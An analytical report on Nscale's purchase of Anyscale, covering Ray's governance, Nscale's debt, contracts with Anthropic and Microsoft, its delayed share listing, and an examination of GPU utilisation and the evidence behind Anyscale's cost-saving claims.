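Influence over an open-source project can also be valuable. Google created Kubernetes and gave it to a foundation in 2015, but still benefited from its engineers' experience and reputation when it sold its own Kubernetes service. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell successful Kubernetes services, and both remain larger than Google in cloud computing. Nscale could use its influence over Ray to make sure the software works well on its newest equipment from the first day. This would be most valuable in the months when a new chip is scarce, though Nvidia has good reason to help its other customers just as quickly.

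### How far the foundation limits Nscale

Nscale's influence over Ray will come mainly from the maintainers it employs. The PyTorch Foundation's governing board, where the highest-paying members have seats, handles budgets and general policy, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into the code. Nscale's planned platinum membership would therefore help it influence the foundation's spending, but would not give it the right to approve or reject changes to Ray.

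The foundation also gives competitors a neutral place to work on Ray, which makes open favouritism difficult. If Nscale's engineers blocked a change that helped Google's chips, Google could object in public, and other contributors could read the code and the arguments.

Quieter forms of favouritism are harder to prevent because the foundation can't tell Nscale's employees what to work on. They could review changes for Nvidia's newest systems within a day and leave a competitor's waiting for a month, or put their best ideas into the private Runtime. Maintainers always have more requests than time, so outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog.

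Some projects limit any one employer's power. In Kubernetes, for example, people from the same company may hold no more than two of the seven seats on the steering committee. Anyscale didn't say in July whether its plan to widen Ray's governance would include a limit like this. If it gave more engineers from other companies final approval over important parts of Ray, that would be a good sign that it meant to share control.

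### Reactions and staff

By early December, no partner cloud or outside Ray maintainer was known to have commented publicly on the sale. Their behaviour in the first weeks suggests they were carrying on as usual. More than 2,000 people attended the Ray conference in San Francisco from 24 to 26 August. Nvidia gave a main talk, and engineers from Google and Microsoft also presented. Verda and Novita, two smaller companies that rent out GPUs, took part in a joint session with Anyscale. Attendance at the training classes rose from about 515 the year before to more than 800.

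This is only mild evidence of goodwill. The conference took place less than four weeks after the announcement, and most speakers must have agreed to appear before they knew about the sale, so next year's conference will be a better test. Companies that depend on Ray also have good reason to stay involved even if they dislike Anyscale's new owner, because leaving would reduce their influence.

At least two of Anyscale's three founders were still publicly active in August. Nishihara opened the conference, and Moritz co-wrote the sandbox announcement. No departures from Anyscale are known, but companies rarely announce when individual engineers leave.

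Employees are more likely to leave after the closing than before it. Those who own shares in a start-up usually have a strong reason to stay until a sale is complete, because that is when they receive their money. Afterwards they may want to start another company or work for a larger laboratory, unless the buyer has given them a reason to stay. Nscale said that Anyscale's entire team would join, but it can't oblige anyone to remain. Outsiders will be able to follow some of this in Ray's public code repository, which records who reviews and approves each change.

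## The objection that Nscale's future depends on building and borrowing

Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs working in September 2026 and had signed contracts that would need many times that number. To supply the rest, it has to find electricity, put up buildings, buy chips and raise the money. Anyscale's software, which divides up Python programs, helps very little with any of these jobs. On this view, Anyscale may make hardly any difference to Nscale for several years, even if it is a good company.

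The argument comes from a wider worry about Nscale, and most of the journalists who have raised it were not writing about Anyscale. Before the Anyscale deal, The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers* called Nscale the "riskiest AI firm", a title that CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank had each held earlier. A later article in The Information, on the unbuilt data centres, called Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant" despite the company's rapid growth and large backlog of contracts. This reporting is still relevant to the purchase because Nscale's money and its managers' time are limited.

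### Revenue, losses and debt

Most of what outsiders know about Nscale's finances comes from its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Nscale filed it on 18 September 2026 and an amended version on 12 November.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $140.6m (January–June) | $307.5m (January–September) |
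| Net loss in 2026 | $1.02bn (January–June) | $1.69bn (January–September) |
| Debt | $137.4m (30 June) | $5.5bn (30 September) |
| Active contracts | $0.5bn (end of 2025) | $6.4bn (12 November) |
| All signed contracts, including active ones | $103.4bn (31 August) | $105.8bn (12 November) |

*The September results are preliminary. Sources: Rijo and Dina.*

Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month totals gives revenue of about $167 million and a loss of about $670 million for July to September. Revenue was higher than in the previous six months combined. Nscale lost roughly $4 for each dollar of revenue, an improvement from more than $7 in the first half, but its loss per month still grew.

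Running costs account for only part of the loss. Direct costs and product development came to about $241 million in the first half, leaving about $920 million of other expenses. These would include overheads, depreciation and finance costs, and possibly accounting charges that use no cash. Before its March funding round, Nscale had raised $433 million from investors in return for future shares, and a company that does this may have to record a loss when those shares rise in value.

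Nscale's debt rose forty-fold in three months. In February, Nscale (2026) had announced a $1.4 billion delayed-draw loan, secured by GPUs, for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. With this kind of loan, the lenders commit the full amount and the borrower takes it in stages. Nscale can't have taken much of it by the end of June, when its total debt was only $137.4 million. It probably began to borrow heavily once equipment started to arrive.

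It would be normal for Nscale to depend on building and borrowing. When it borrows to buy GPUs for a waiting customer, the customer's payments repay the loan, but borrowing to cover ordinary losses brings in no such revenue. How much Nscale borrows for each purpose would therefore be a better guide to its health than its total debt. GPUs also lose value within a few years, so lenders usually want to be repaid before the customer's contract ends.

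In September, Nscale also agreed to more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which investors can later exchange for shares. Nvidia committed $2 billion of it, twice the amount in the first filing. Forkast, a financial news site, notes that Nvidia is due to supply about 194,000 of its Vera Rubin chips for Nscale's contracts, so some of Nvidia's money will return to it as payment for chips. This arrangement helps Nscale as long as Nvidia is willing to invest. Dina cites a report in The Information that Nscale's deals depend on Nvidia keeping up its pace of investment.

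Nscale has become less confident about its cash. It had previously said its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more finance in 2027. *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026) reports this change in the amended prospectus.

### Signed contracts and working machines

Only about 6% of the contract value in the November filing was active, up from a little over 1% at the end of 2025. Nscale has therefore been turning contracts into working services, but it has been signing new ones much faster. Total contract value grew by $67.8 billion over that period, while the active part grew by $5.9 billion.

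The GPU figures follow the same pattern. Autobound, which sells business data to sales teams, put the total of active and contracted GPUs at about 289,000 in the second quarter. In the September filing, the total was 461,000. About 25,000 were active in both cases. A figure of 50,000 active GPUs for November is unconfirmed, although a sharp increase would fit the jump in revenue over the summer.

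Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average and would bring in about $18 billion a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. At its July-to-September rate, Nscale earns less than $700 million a year, so it would have to grow about 27-fold to deliver what it has already sold. The Energy Mag adds that Nscale had not publicly disclosed how much of the contract value depends on construction milestones, available capacity or other conditions.

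### The Anthropic contract

Nscale's largest customer is Anthropic, which agreed to rent computing power at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports a six-year term and about 460 megawatts of capacity. The contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, or about $7.4 billion a year. At full power, the site would use about 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year.

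Nscale must raise at least $30 billion in debt and new share capital to build the site. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or doesn't bring the project into operation on time, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese report on the filings and the delayed listing. Lenders will be more willing to finance the site if they can count on Anthropic's rent, but they can't fully count on it until Nscale has the loans.

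A rough calculation indicates how much room Nscale has. Suppose the site costs exactly $30 billion, Nscale borrows $24 billion of that at 9% a year and repays it in equal parts over the six years, and electricity costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Illustration, over six years | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | 44.6 |
| Construction and chips | −30.0 |
| Interest | −7.6 |
| Electricity | −1.2 |
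| Left for staff, repairs, tax and profit | 5.8 |

The building and power plant would still be worth something after six years, and the chips might be too, so the contract could be quite profitable. But if the site opened a year late with the money already borrowed, the extra interest alone would be about $2.2 billion, more than a third of what remains. Anthropic might also have left by then. Nothing Anyscale sells would make the site open sooner.

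Chips account for $47 billion of the about $71 billion that the full campus and its power plant would cost, according to planning documents cited by The Next Web. Nscale can wait to buy many of the chips until the buildings are nearly ready, which limits its losses if construction runs late. But it also has to trust Nvidia to deliver them when it needs them.

There are good reasons to think the demand is real. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale. Both companies have therefore described the agreement in documents for investors, who can sue over false statements. Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* reports that Google and Microsoft had both discussed taking the capacity that went to Anthropic, so Nscale might well find another tenant if Anthropic left.

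But that tenant would need the same building and power supply, so Nscale would still have to finance them. Anthropic also has other suppliers, so it would depend less on Nscale than Nscale does on it. Semafor lists Anthropic's agreements with the computing company Fluidstack, for $50 billion, and with SpaceX, for $45 billion.

Holloway (2026), in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*, reported in October that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing a second agreement. Nscale can't have added it to its contracts by 12 November, because its contract total had risen by only $2.4 billion since August.

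### The Microsoft contracts

Microsoft was Nscale's main customer before Anthropic, and it has given up two large blocks of planned capacity in 2026.

The larger was in West Virginia. In August, SiliconANGLE described Microsoft as the main tenant of the Monarch campus and said it had commissioned 1.35 gigawatts there in March. According to The Next Web, Microsoft had signed a letter of intent, which usually records a plan without committing either side to it. Microsoft withdrew during the summer, and Anthropic became the main tenant instead.

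Nscale replaced Microsoft with Anthropic within months, and although Anthropic took only about a third as much capacity, this makes the loss look less serious than its size suggests. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale is known to have explained the withdrawal, so blaming delays would be a guess.

The stated cause of the second withdrawal, from a planned data centre in Loughton, Essex, was a lack of power. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* had reported that the site would open in the last quarter of 2026, with 50 megawatts at first and 90 later. In October, Wheatley cited a Telegraph report that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent the site. UK grid officials had told Nscale that they couldn't provide enough power until the 2030s. Nscale had planned to install 23,040 GPUs there, almost as many as it was running in total in September.

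Nscale did not deny the report. Its spokesperson said that the relationship with Microsoft was still "strong and long-term", that the grid problem did not affect other contracts, and that Nscale was looking for another source of power for Loughton. The other projects in the same agreement, in Texas, Portugal and Norway, were still believed to be on schedule. But Nscale had reportedly struggled at a Norwegian site with leaks in the cooling system, regulatory problems and a fire.

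Sacra's *Nscale* adds that Microsoft has an option, but no obligation, to take a further 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027. Some accounts suggest that Microsoft let an option lapse, but it isn't clear that they mean this one, and they may be confusing it with the letter of intent for West Virginia.

Press estimates of the Microsoft contracts differ. Wheatley gives $24 billion for the four-site agreement of 2025, while SiliconANGLE gives $14 billion for what seems to be much the same work. The S-1 implies a much higher figure of up to $43.8 billion, which is the $88.4 billion for the two customers minus Anthropic's $44.6 billion. This may be because Nscale signed further contracts with Microsoft, or because the press counted only part of the original ones.

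Loughton's share was probably small. If the $24 billion covered about 200,000 GPUs at a similar price each, the 23,040 at Loughton would account for nearly $3 billion. Nscale's contract total still rose between August and November, so if Nscale had removed Loughton from the total, new business more than made up for the loss.

### Whether the two largest customers would use Anyscale

At the end of August, Anthropic accounted for up to 43% of Nscale's total contract value and Microsoft for up to 42%. If Nscale signed the second Anthropic agreement and nothing else changed, the two customers' combined share would rise from 85% to about 90%, with Anthropic alone at 60%.

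Microsoft has little reason to buy Anyscale's software from Nscale. It already sells Anyscale on Azure, has its own Ray engineers and gives customers a free package for managing Ray clusters. Some Azure customers might one day use Anyscale on GPUs that Microsoft rents from Nscale. Anyscale would earn a fee from them, but it could have earned the same fee as an independent company.

Anthropic hasn't said whether it would use Anyscale at Monarch. A company that trains frontier models employs many engineers to run large clusters, and Anthropic could use Ray for free. It might pay for help with a particular problem, but this would add very little to a contract worth more than $7 billion a year.

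The software matters even less to Nscale because large customers usually reserve clusters for years and pay for them whether or not the GPUs are busy. If better scheduling lets Anthropic finish a training run sooner, Anthropic benefits, but Nscale collects the same rent. Anthropic might value the improvement enough to choose Nscale again, but it would first need a working data centre at Monarch.

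Anyscale's engineers could still help Nscale keep large customers' training runs going, and a good record might help it win the next contract. But Nscale could hire people for this work without buying a software company.

The better prospects are in the remaining 15%. In September, Nscale announced a $3.5 billion contract with Figure, which builds humanoid robots. Ray is well suited to robotics work, and Bedrock Robotics already pays for Anyscale, so Figure might pay for it too. But Figure signed with Nscale before Anyscale was available on Nscale's machines, so it evidently didn't need Anyscale's software to choose Nscale.

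### The argument for smaller customers

Defenders of the purchase can accept most of these facts and argue that they support it. If two customers can decide Nscale's future, it badly needs others, and Anyscale already sells to them. Loughton shows the danger of depending on one customer, whose departure left a planned site of 23,040 GPUs without a tenant. If fifty companies had been sharing the site, some might have accepted space elsewhere or waited for another power supply.

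The difficulty is that Anyscale's customers would bring small contracts. Suppose a typical one moved $5 million a year of GPU work to Nscale and signed for 5.7 years, the average length of Nscale's contracts. Its contract would be worth $28.5 million, and Nscale would need about 123 such customers to match Figure alone. Smaller companies are also likely to sign for shorter periods. A lender with $24 billion at stake would be much more reassured by one six-year contract with a rich company than by a hundred small contracts that might end next year.

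The argument is stronger when measured by revenue than by contract value. Anyscale's revenue is unknown, but $100 million a year would be about 15% of Nscale's annualized July-to-September revenue and about 0.6% of the $18 billion a year that Nscale hopes to earn from its signed contracts. Anyscale could therefore add noticeably to revenue in 2027, when most of Nscale's sites will be unfinished, but become a small part of the company if Nscale builds everything it has promised.

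This revenue also doesn't depend on construction. Anyscale's customers use other clouds, so they would keep paying even if Monarch opened a year late. That is an advantage for a company whose other income has to wait for buildings, but the revenue is too small to pay for them. Even if Anyscale kept all of that $100 million, it would cover less than two weeks of Nscale's recent losses.

Nscale also has reasons to buy early. It expects up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028, and integrating the software closely with its data centres would take much of the time until then. If it waited for the buildings, a competitor might buy Anyscale first. The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about Nscale than as a reason to reject the purchase. How much it matters depends largely on whether Anyscale takes money that the building programme needs. A payment in shares would use no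 cash, while a cash payment at the reported price would equal about 5% of the minimum that Nscale must raise for Anthropic's site. That would be awkward, because Nscale already expects to need more money in 2027, but not decisive.

### The delayed share listing

Nscale planned to raise some of the money by listing its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. It sent the regulator a confidential draft on 17 February and, as Nscale (2026) announced, filed its public S-1 on 18 September. Rijo notes that the S-1 left the number of shares and their price blank. Nscale proposed to use the proceeds for general purposes, including data centres, technology development and running costs, so investors could not tell how much would go into software.

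On 10 November, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed a report that executives might wait until 2027 to list. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and Nscale filed its amendment two days later, which suggested that preparations were continuing. By 3 December a delay looked much more likely, as people familiar with the plans said Nscale was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change.

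Nscale delayed its IPO to 2027 partly because shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November, as investors became less sure about spending on AI data centres. Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) also blames Nscale's construction problems in the UK and Norway.

Nscale had also hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Even the lower figure is above the $14.6 billion at which Nscale raised money in March, so investors don't seem to think the company is failing, but they appear to value its unbuilt sites much less than Nscale does.

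The valuation affects how much of the company Nscale must sell. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Nscale wanted to raise about $3 billion. New investors would own about 9% of the company if it were worth $35 billion after the sale, or about 17% if it were worth $17.5 billion. The money would cover only a tenth of what Nscale needs for the Anthropic site, so the listing matters at least as much because it might attract lenders. A listed company can borrow more easily because it has to publish regular accounts and can sell more shares later.

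As of early December, Nscale was still private, with no fixed listing date. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, had slowed hiring until the shares are listed. If the purchase of Anyscale closes on schedule, Anyscale's 200 staff will join during that slowdown, when Nscale may be reluctant to hire the extra engineers it would need to combine the two companies' products.

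## How much more work software can get from the same GPUs

A company that rents GPUs pays for them even when they sit idle, so software that keeps them busy can save a lot of money. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support large savings on some jobs, especially those that mix CPUs and GPUs. Customers can get nearly all of these savings on any cloud, and they often keep most of the money.

### Three meanings of "utilisation"

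Companies use "utilisation" for at least three measures. One is the share of rented hours in which a job holds the GPU, even if the job does nothing with it. Another is the share of time in which the GPU is running a program. A third is the number of calculations a job completes as a share of the most the GPU could do in the same time.

Suppose a company rents a GPU for 100 hours. Jobs hold it for 80 of those hours, the GPU is busy for 60% of that time, and while busy it does half the arithmetic it could. The company could truthfully report utilisation of 80%, 48% or 24%.

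Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports busy time, which can be very misleading. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a program can register as 100% utilisation on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, while using only one of its 108 groups of processors. They therefore measured the average share of these groups at work, which is a stricter form of busy time.

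Even a GPU with every group at work may do far less arithmetic than its maximum, because it often waits for data from its own memory. This is common when generating text, since the GPU has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. Better scheduling doesn't remove that wait, so software like Ray can't recover all of the unused arithmetic capacity.

### Measurements in real clusters

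Sheinberg and colleagues took readings every tenth of a second from 319 A100s at Princeton University in autumn 2024. Over ten days, an average of 29% of the GPUs' processor groups were active, and jobs used 16% of the GPUs' memory. Users still had to queue, with a median wait of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Jobs that never used their GPU took up 2.8% of the reserved time, so most of the waste came from jobs that used their GPUs lightly.

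They suggest running several jobs on one GPU. Ray can do this within its own cluster, but Slurm or Kubernetes usually handles sharing among unrelated users.

*DeepShare* (2026) reports an even lower figure, 19.8%, for one week on 219 GPUs at another university. Each group there had a fixed monthly quota, used it in bursts and then left its GPUs idle while others waited. The paper also cites studies that found 25% to 52% on production clusters, which serve live products or large organisations.

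University figures probably exaggerate the problem for companies. Academic clusters handle many short jobs, debugging runs and interactive sessions, according to *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026). A large company training one model for weeks has fewer idle periods.

Few good public figures exist for the share of hours that GPUs are in use, perhaps because a GPU cloud that published one would reveal how much of its capacity it hadn't sold. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected average of under 30% for researchers who each have their own machine. The paper proposes to check this by sampling how active the GPUs are, which is a different measure from the share of hours in use.

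Research on the Chinese company Alibaba's production clusters explains why whole GPUs go unused. According to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), plenty of GPUs are idle, but they are scattered over many machines, lack the CPUs to go with them, are too far apart on the network or are already reserved.

Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput when it trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. The job was well run, and Meta had strong reasons to make it fast. NVIDIA says its data-preparation tool, which can run on Ray Data, keeps the workers in GPU stages busy more than 99% of the time after warming up. Both figures can describe an efficient system, because the first measures how much arithmetic the GPUs do relative to their peak, and the second measures how often the workers are busy.

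### What an idle GPU costs

The cost of a useful GPU-hour is the rental price divided by utilisation. A customer who pays $3 an hour and gets 40% utilisation spends $7.50 per useful hour. At 60% utilisation, the cost falls by a third to $5.00. Better utilisation could save this customer at most 60%, because a useful hour would still cost $3 at 100% utilisation.

The software has to cost less than it saves. At 60% utilisation, a useful hour would cost $7.50 again if the customer paid $4.50 an hour for the GPU and software together. That leaves at most $1.50 per GPU-hour for the software, or less if the customer could get part of the gain from free Ray.

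This calculation assumes that finished work rises in step with utilisation, which may not be true. A program that handles images one at a time can keep a GPU busy for longer than one that handles them in batches, yet finish fewer images. The cost of a finished job, such as labelling a million images, is therefore a better guide than any utilisation figure.

### Who keeps the saving

A cloud that charges by the hour earns the same from a rented GPU whether it is idle or busy. Suppose a customer needs 1,000 useful GPU-hours.

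| | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the customer rents | 2,500 | 1,667 |
| Customer's bill at $3 an hour | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Hours the cloud can rent to others | 0 | 833 |
| Cloud's revenue if nobody wants them | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Cloud's revenue if others take them | $7,500 | $7,500 |

The customer saves $2,500, and the cloud either loses $2,500 or breaks even. The customer might do more work because it costs less, but it would have to do 50% more to rent as many hours as before.

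A GPU shortage like the one in late 2026 protects the cloud provider from this loss, since another customer will take the spare hours. But the provider has to raise its price to come out ahead. It has some room to do that, because customers who get more done on each GPU can afford to pay more per hour.

A provider gains more directly when it charges for output. Suppose Nscale owns a GPU that costs it $2 an hour, and customers pay $10 for the tokens the GPU can generate in an hour at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the GPU brings in $4 an hour and makes a profit of $2. At 60%, it brings in $6 and the profit doubles to $4. Nscale would need enough customers to buy the extra tokens, and competitors with similar software would eventually push the price down.

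Customers who run their own models keep this gain. Microsoft charges them for the time their machines are on when they use its Kubernetes service, so they pay nothing more if they get more tokens per hour from a GPU.

Nscale could also sell the software as a managed service. If it added 75 cents to the $3 price, the customer in the table would pay $6,250, still 17% less than before. Nscale would collect $1,250 of that for software, with little extra machine cost. If it could rent out the spare hours at $3, its total revenue would rise from $7,500 to $8,750. If a glut left those hours unsold, its revenue would fall to $6,250.

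Anyscale's pricing creates a similar conflict. On Azure, it charges for the processors and memory that customers use, so software that finishes a job in fewer hours reduces Anyscale's fee for that job. On another company's cloud, however, Nscale would collect the fee while its competitor lost the rental income.

Nscale has little chance to gain in any of these ways from most of its signed business, because large customers like Anthropic reserve their capacity for years. Its best chance is with smaller customers who buy tokens or managed software.

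### The claim of up to 90% lower cost

The claim of up to 90% lower total cost, which The Next Web repeated in July, comes from the press release for Anyscale's Azure preview. Anyscale (2026) said customers had reported this saving compared with systems that combine cloud data-processing engines with hosted, pay-per-token model APIs, a type of service Anyscale itself sold until 2024.

Anyscale named no customer, job or amount of money behind the figure. *Anyscale on Azure Enters Public Preview* (Stanley, Hu and Gupta, 2026), published the same day, describes the product in detail but reports no test of the saving either.

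A 90% cost reduction means ten times as much work per dollar. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would multiply the work by only 2.5, so another factor of four would have to come from elsewhere. Marketing for the Azure product also includes the claim that Anyscale's customers run GPUs at over 80% utilisation, compared with a usual 30–40%, and spend 40–60% less on them. The measure of utilisation is unspecified, but these figures are at least consistent with each other, since going from 40% to 80% would halve the cost.

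The choice of model could easily account for the difference. Suppose a company pays $5 per million tokens to have a large hosted model sort its documents, then finds that a small open model on rented GPUs does the job well enough for 50 cents. It saves 90%, even if those GPUs are idle more than half the time. Anyscale may make the switch easier, but the company could also run the small model with the free version of Ray or with vLLM alone.

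On a product page, Anyscale uses the same percentage for a different claim, that spot instances can cut costs by up to 90% compared with open-source Ray. Spot instances are discounted machines that cloud providers can take back at short notice. Another Anyscale page puts the saving from spot instances and elastic training at up to 60%. These discounts lower the hourly price of a GPU but don't increase the amount of work it does in an hour.

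### Anyscale's tests against free Ray

Anyscale has published much better evidence for the narrower claim that its private Runtime is faster than the free version of Ray. Liaw and Wang (2025), in *Announcing Anyscale Runtime for Faster, Cheaper and More Resilient AI*, give times for several jobs and link to the code, so others can rerun the jobs.

Liaw and Wang's main GPU test used CPUs and GPUs together to run a vision model on about 10 terabytes of images. On a cluster of fixed size, free Ray took 772 seconds and the Runtime took 431, which made the Runtime 1.8 times as fast. The cost fell by more, from $170 to $63. On identical machines, the cost should fall in proportion to the time, and they don't explain the difference.

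They repeated the job on clusters that could add and remove machines as needed. The job then cost $142 with free Ray and $23 with the Runtime, a saving of 84%. Letting the cluster change size cut the cost by 16% with free Ray and by 63% with the Runtime, so much of Anyscale's advantage here came from making better use of a changing cluster. A team with free Ray might reduce that advantage by choosing its machines more carefully.

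The other results vary a great deal:

- A recommendation service handled 6,300 requests a second, compared with 900 on free Ray, with four copies of the model on GPUs.
- Processing live video was about 40% faster.
- A standard database query on 128 CPUs took 99 seconds instead of about 913. The summary at the top of the post gives a speed-up of only 2.5 times for this kind of work.
- Preparing tables of data for training was at least ten times faster, on data sets from 1 gigabyte to 1 terabyte.

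The two tenfold gains are impressive but are weak evidence of gains on GPUs, because the database query used only CPUs and preparing tables is usually CPU work as well. Anyscale also chose the jobs, and free Ray has improved since. Two versions of free Ray can differ in speed as much as the Runtime and free Ray do. Anyscale's *Benchmarking Multimodal AI Workloads on Ray Data* reports that an image classification test took 990 seconds on Ray 2.49.2 and 456 seconds on a trial version of 2.50 with its new way of downloading images, a gain anyone could get for free.

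### What named customers report

Customers' results reflect everyday use better than benchmarks do but are harder to check. Liaw and Wang report that TripAdvisor saved 70% when it converted large batches of text or other data into the lists of numbers that search systems compare. Other case studies and product pages from Anyscale report savings of various sizes at Instacart, Canva, Ferret AI and the satellite-data company LiveEO. *Anastasia accelerates ML processing 9x and cuts costs 87%* describes a forecasting company that had been using ordinary Python and Amazon's batch-job service.

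| Customer | Type of work | Reported saving | Work for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Running language models | 90% | 10 times |
| Anastasia | Forecasting demand | 87% | 7.7 times |
| TripAdvisor | Preparing data for search | 70% | 3.3 times |
| LiveEO | Satellite and map data | 65% | 2.9 times |
| Canva | Not specified | 50% | 2 times |
| Ferret AI | Not specified | 20% | 1.25 times |

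*The last column is calculated from the saving. Anyscale describes Instacart's inference as ten times cheaper.*

Of these customers, only Instacart reached 90%, and only for running language models, where the previous supplier's prices can matter more than utilisation. Three of the six got at most 2.9 times as much work for their money. Since Anyscale presumably publicises its best results, a typical new customer should expect smaller gains than those in the table.

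The gain also depends on what a customer used before. Anastasia's old system couldn't easily spread its work over many machines, so free Ray alone might have brought much of the same gain. An unnamed reviewer on AWS, Amazon's cloud, reported 67% lower computing costs but credited much of the saving to spot instances.

Liaw and Wang report that Geotab, which analyses data from vehicles, processed 43 times as much video with four times better GPU utilisation. Busier GPUs would explain a fourfold gain. The remaining factor of about 11 must have come from other changes, such as faster code, better batching or more machines.

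### Tests by a competitor, and Anyscale's reply

The best-documented dispute is with Daft, a data-processing tool that can run on Ray. *Benchmarks for Multimodal AI Workloads* (Ho, 2025), written for the company behind Daft, reports results from four jobs run on eight small Amazon machines, each with one GPU and four virtual CPUs. Daft was between 2.2 and 7.6 times as fast as Ray Data. On the audio and document jobs, Ray Data was slower than even Spark.

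Anyscale repeated the tests on the same type of machine. It couldn't get most of Daft's data, so it assembled similar datasets. It also used newer versions of Ray for some jobs and changed the Ray programs, for instance to discard data they no longer needed.

| Time in seconds | Daft (Ho) | Ray Data (Ho) | Daft (Anyscale) | Ray Data (Anyscale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audio | 382 | 1,760 | 511 | 313 |
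| Processing PDFs | 114 | 872 | 51 | 29 |
| Classifying images | 263 | 1,410 | 315 | 456 |
| Finding objects in video | 706 | 1,554 | 759 | 922 |

Ray Data now won two jobs and lost two. Just discarding the raw PDFs after reading them cut the PDF job from 149 seconds to 29. This supports one of Ho's complaints, that Ray Data left too much tuning to the user. Anyscale said version 2.51 would do this step automatically.

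The hardware also mattered in the image job. Both systems used less than 20% of the GPUs' capacity on the small machines, because four virtual CPUs couldn't prepare images fast enough. With 32 virtual CPUs per GPU, Ray Data took 111 seconds and Daft took 195. Those machines cost more, however, and the two systems' cheapest runs differed by only one cent, at 43 cents for Ray and 44 for Daft.

Anyscale then ran a much larger job, with 4 terabytes of images, 40 GPU machines and 64 CPU machines. Ray Data took 106 seconds and Daft took 753. Ray's results page opens with a summary in which Ray wins all five jobs, but further down it shows that Ray lost on the small machines. Those later results are more relevant to a team with a small cluster.

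### Tests by people with less at stake

Ma and colleagues used 64 GPUs to read 3,689 PDFs, which took 4,946 seconds with Ray Data, 6,049 with Daft and 8,874 with the document tool's own method. They were promoting their own system, RayOrch, but had no obvious reason to favour Ray Data over Daft.

Ray Data therefore finished 44% sooner than the tool without it, on the same GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cost would fall from about $473 to $264. This is some of the best evidence of the typical gain from installing the free version of Ray. On the video job, Ray Data and Daft took almost the same time with 8 GPUs, but with 64, Ray Data took 0.43 hours and Daft took 0.53.

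*Modern Data Processing Engines Compared* (2026), a test by an individual engineer, found no overall winner among six tools. It reports that Ray Data and Daft were up to 18 times faster than Spark on jobs that involve both media and GPUs. The largest gap between Daft and Spark in Ho's test is also 18 times, so this figure may not be a separate measurement.

Ray does worse with plain text. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025), a paper on a tool for preparing training data, recommends Ray for images and video but Alibaba's MaxCompute for large text-only jobs. MaxCompute took 1.5 times as long as Ray to process images and video on the same number of processor cores.

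A company may also gain more from changing the job itself than from changing the scheduler. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (2026) describes a data-preparation system that uses extra GPU memory to avoid repeating calculations. On one set of videos, it reached 94.6% GPU utilisation, compared with 28.4% for Data-Juicer and 12.8% for Daft.

The fastest option can cost more than a slower one. Ray Data's developers timed one pass through the training data for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 32 A100s. The usual PyTorch data loader took 111 hours and cost $18,192. Ray, with 40 smaller machines added to help prepare the data, took 77 hours (31% less) and cost $16,275 (11% less), including the extra machines. The simpler approach of preparing all the data before training took 90 hours but cost only $14,753.

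### Gains that need hardware and software designed together

All the gains so far came from software that runs on ordinary rented machines, including those of Nscale's competitors. Snowflake, which sells data-processing services, used Ray Data in a product that it says cuts computing costs by up to 5.8 times compared with two rivals' services.

The companies' argument for joint design holds only if making the software and the data centre for each other brings a further gain. The clearest measured example is still Nvidia's 13% speed-up from placing Ray actors according to the network layout. That is useful, but much smaller than the gains from fixing a badly arranged job.

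Anyscale has also worked directly with Nvidia. In March, Anyscale (2026) announced that Ray Data would work with cuDF, Nvidia's software for processing tables on GPUs, and claimed 80% lower data-processing costs on the RTX PRO 4500, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Although this matches software to a particular chip, other clouds can buy the same chip, and Digital IT News' *Ray Data Powers Cost-Efficient Multimodal AI Workloads* reports that the new features are coming to both Ray and Anyscale's platform.

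Anyscale got a similar result working with Google, a cloud company that didn't own it. The two companies changed how Ray Serve passes requests and answers between machines, partly to make vLLM run as fast with Ray Serve as it does without Ray. Google Cloud describes changes to Ray Serve and to vLLM's connection with Ray that other clouds can also use.

Alibaba's idle GPUs suggest that an owner might get more work from its GPUs by pairing them with more CPUs. A company that builds its own data centres and knows its customers' jobs could buy machines with more CPUs per GPU, or put spare CPU machines nearby. In Anyscale's image test, going from 4 to 16 virtual CPUs per GPU cut the time by 68% and the cost by 48%. Customers can already choose such machines on Amazon's cloud, so Nscale would have to offer a better mix or a lower price.

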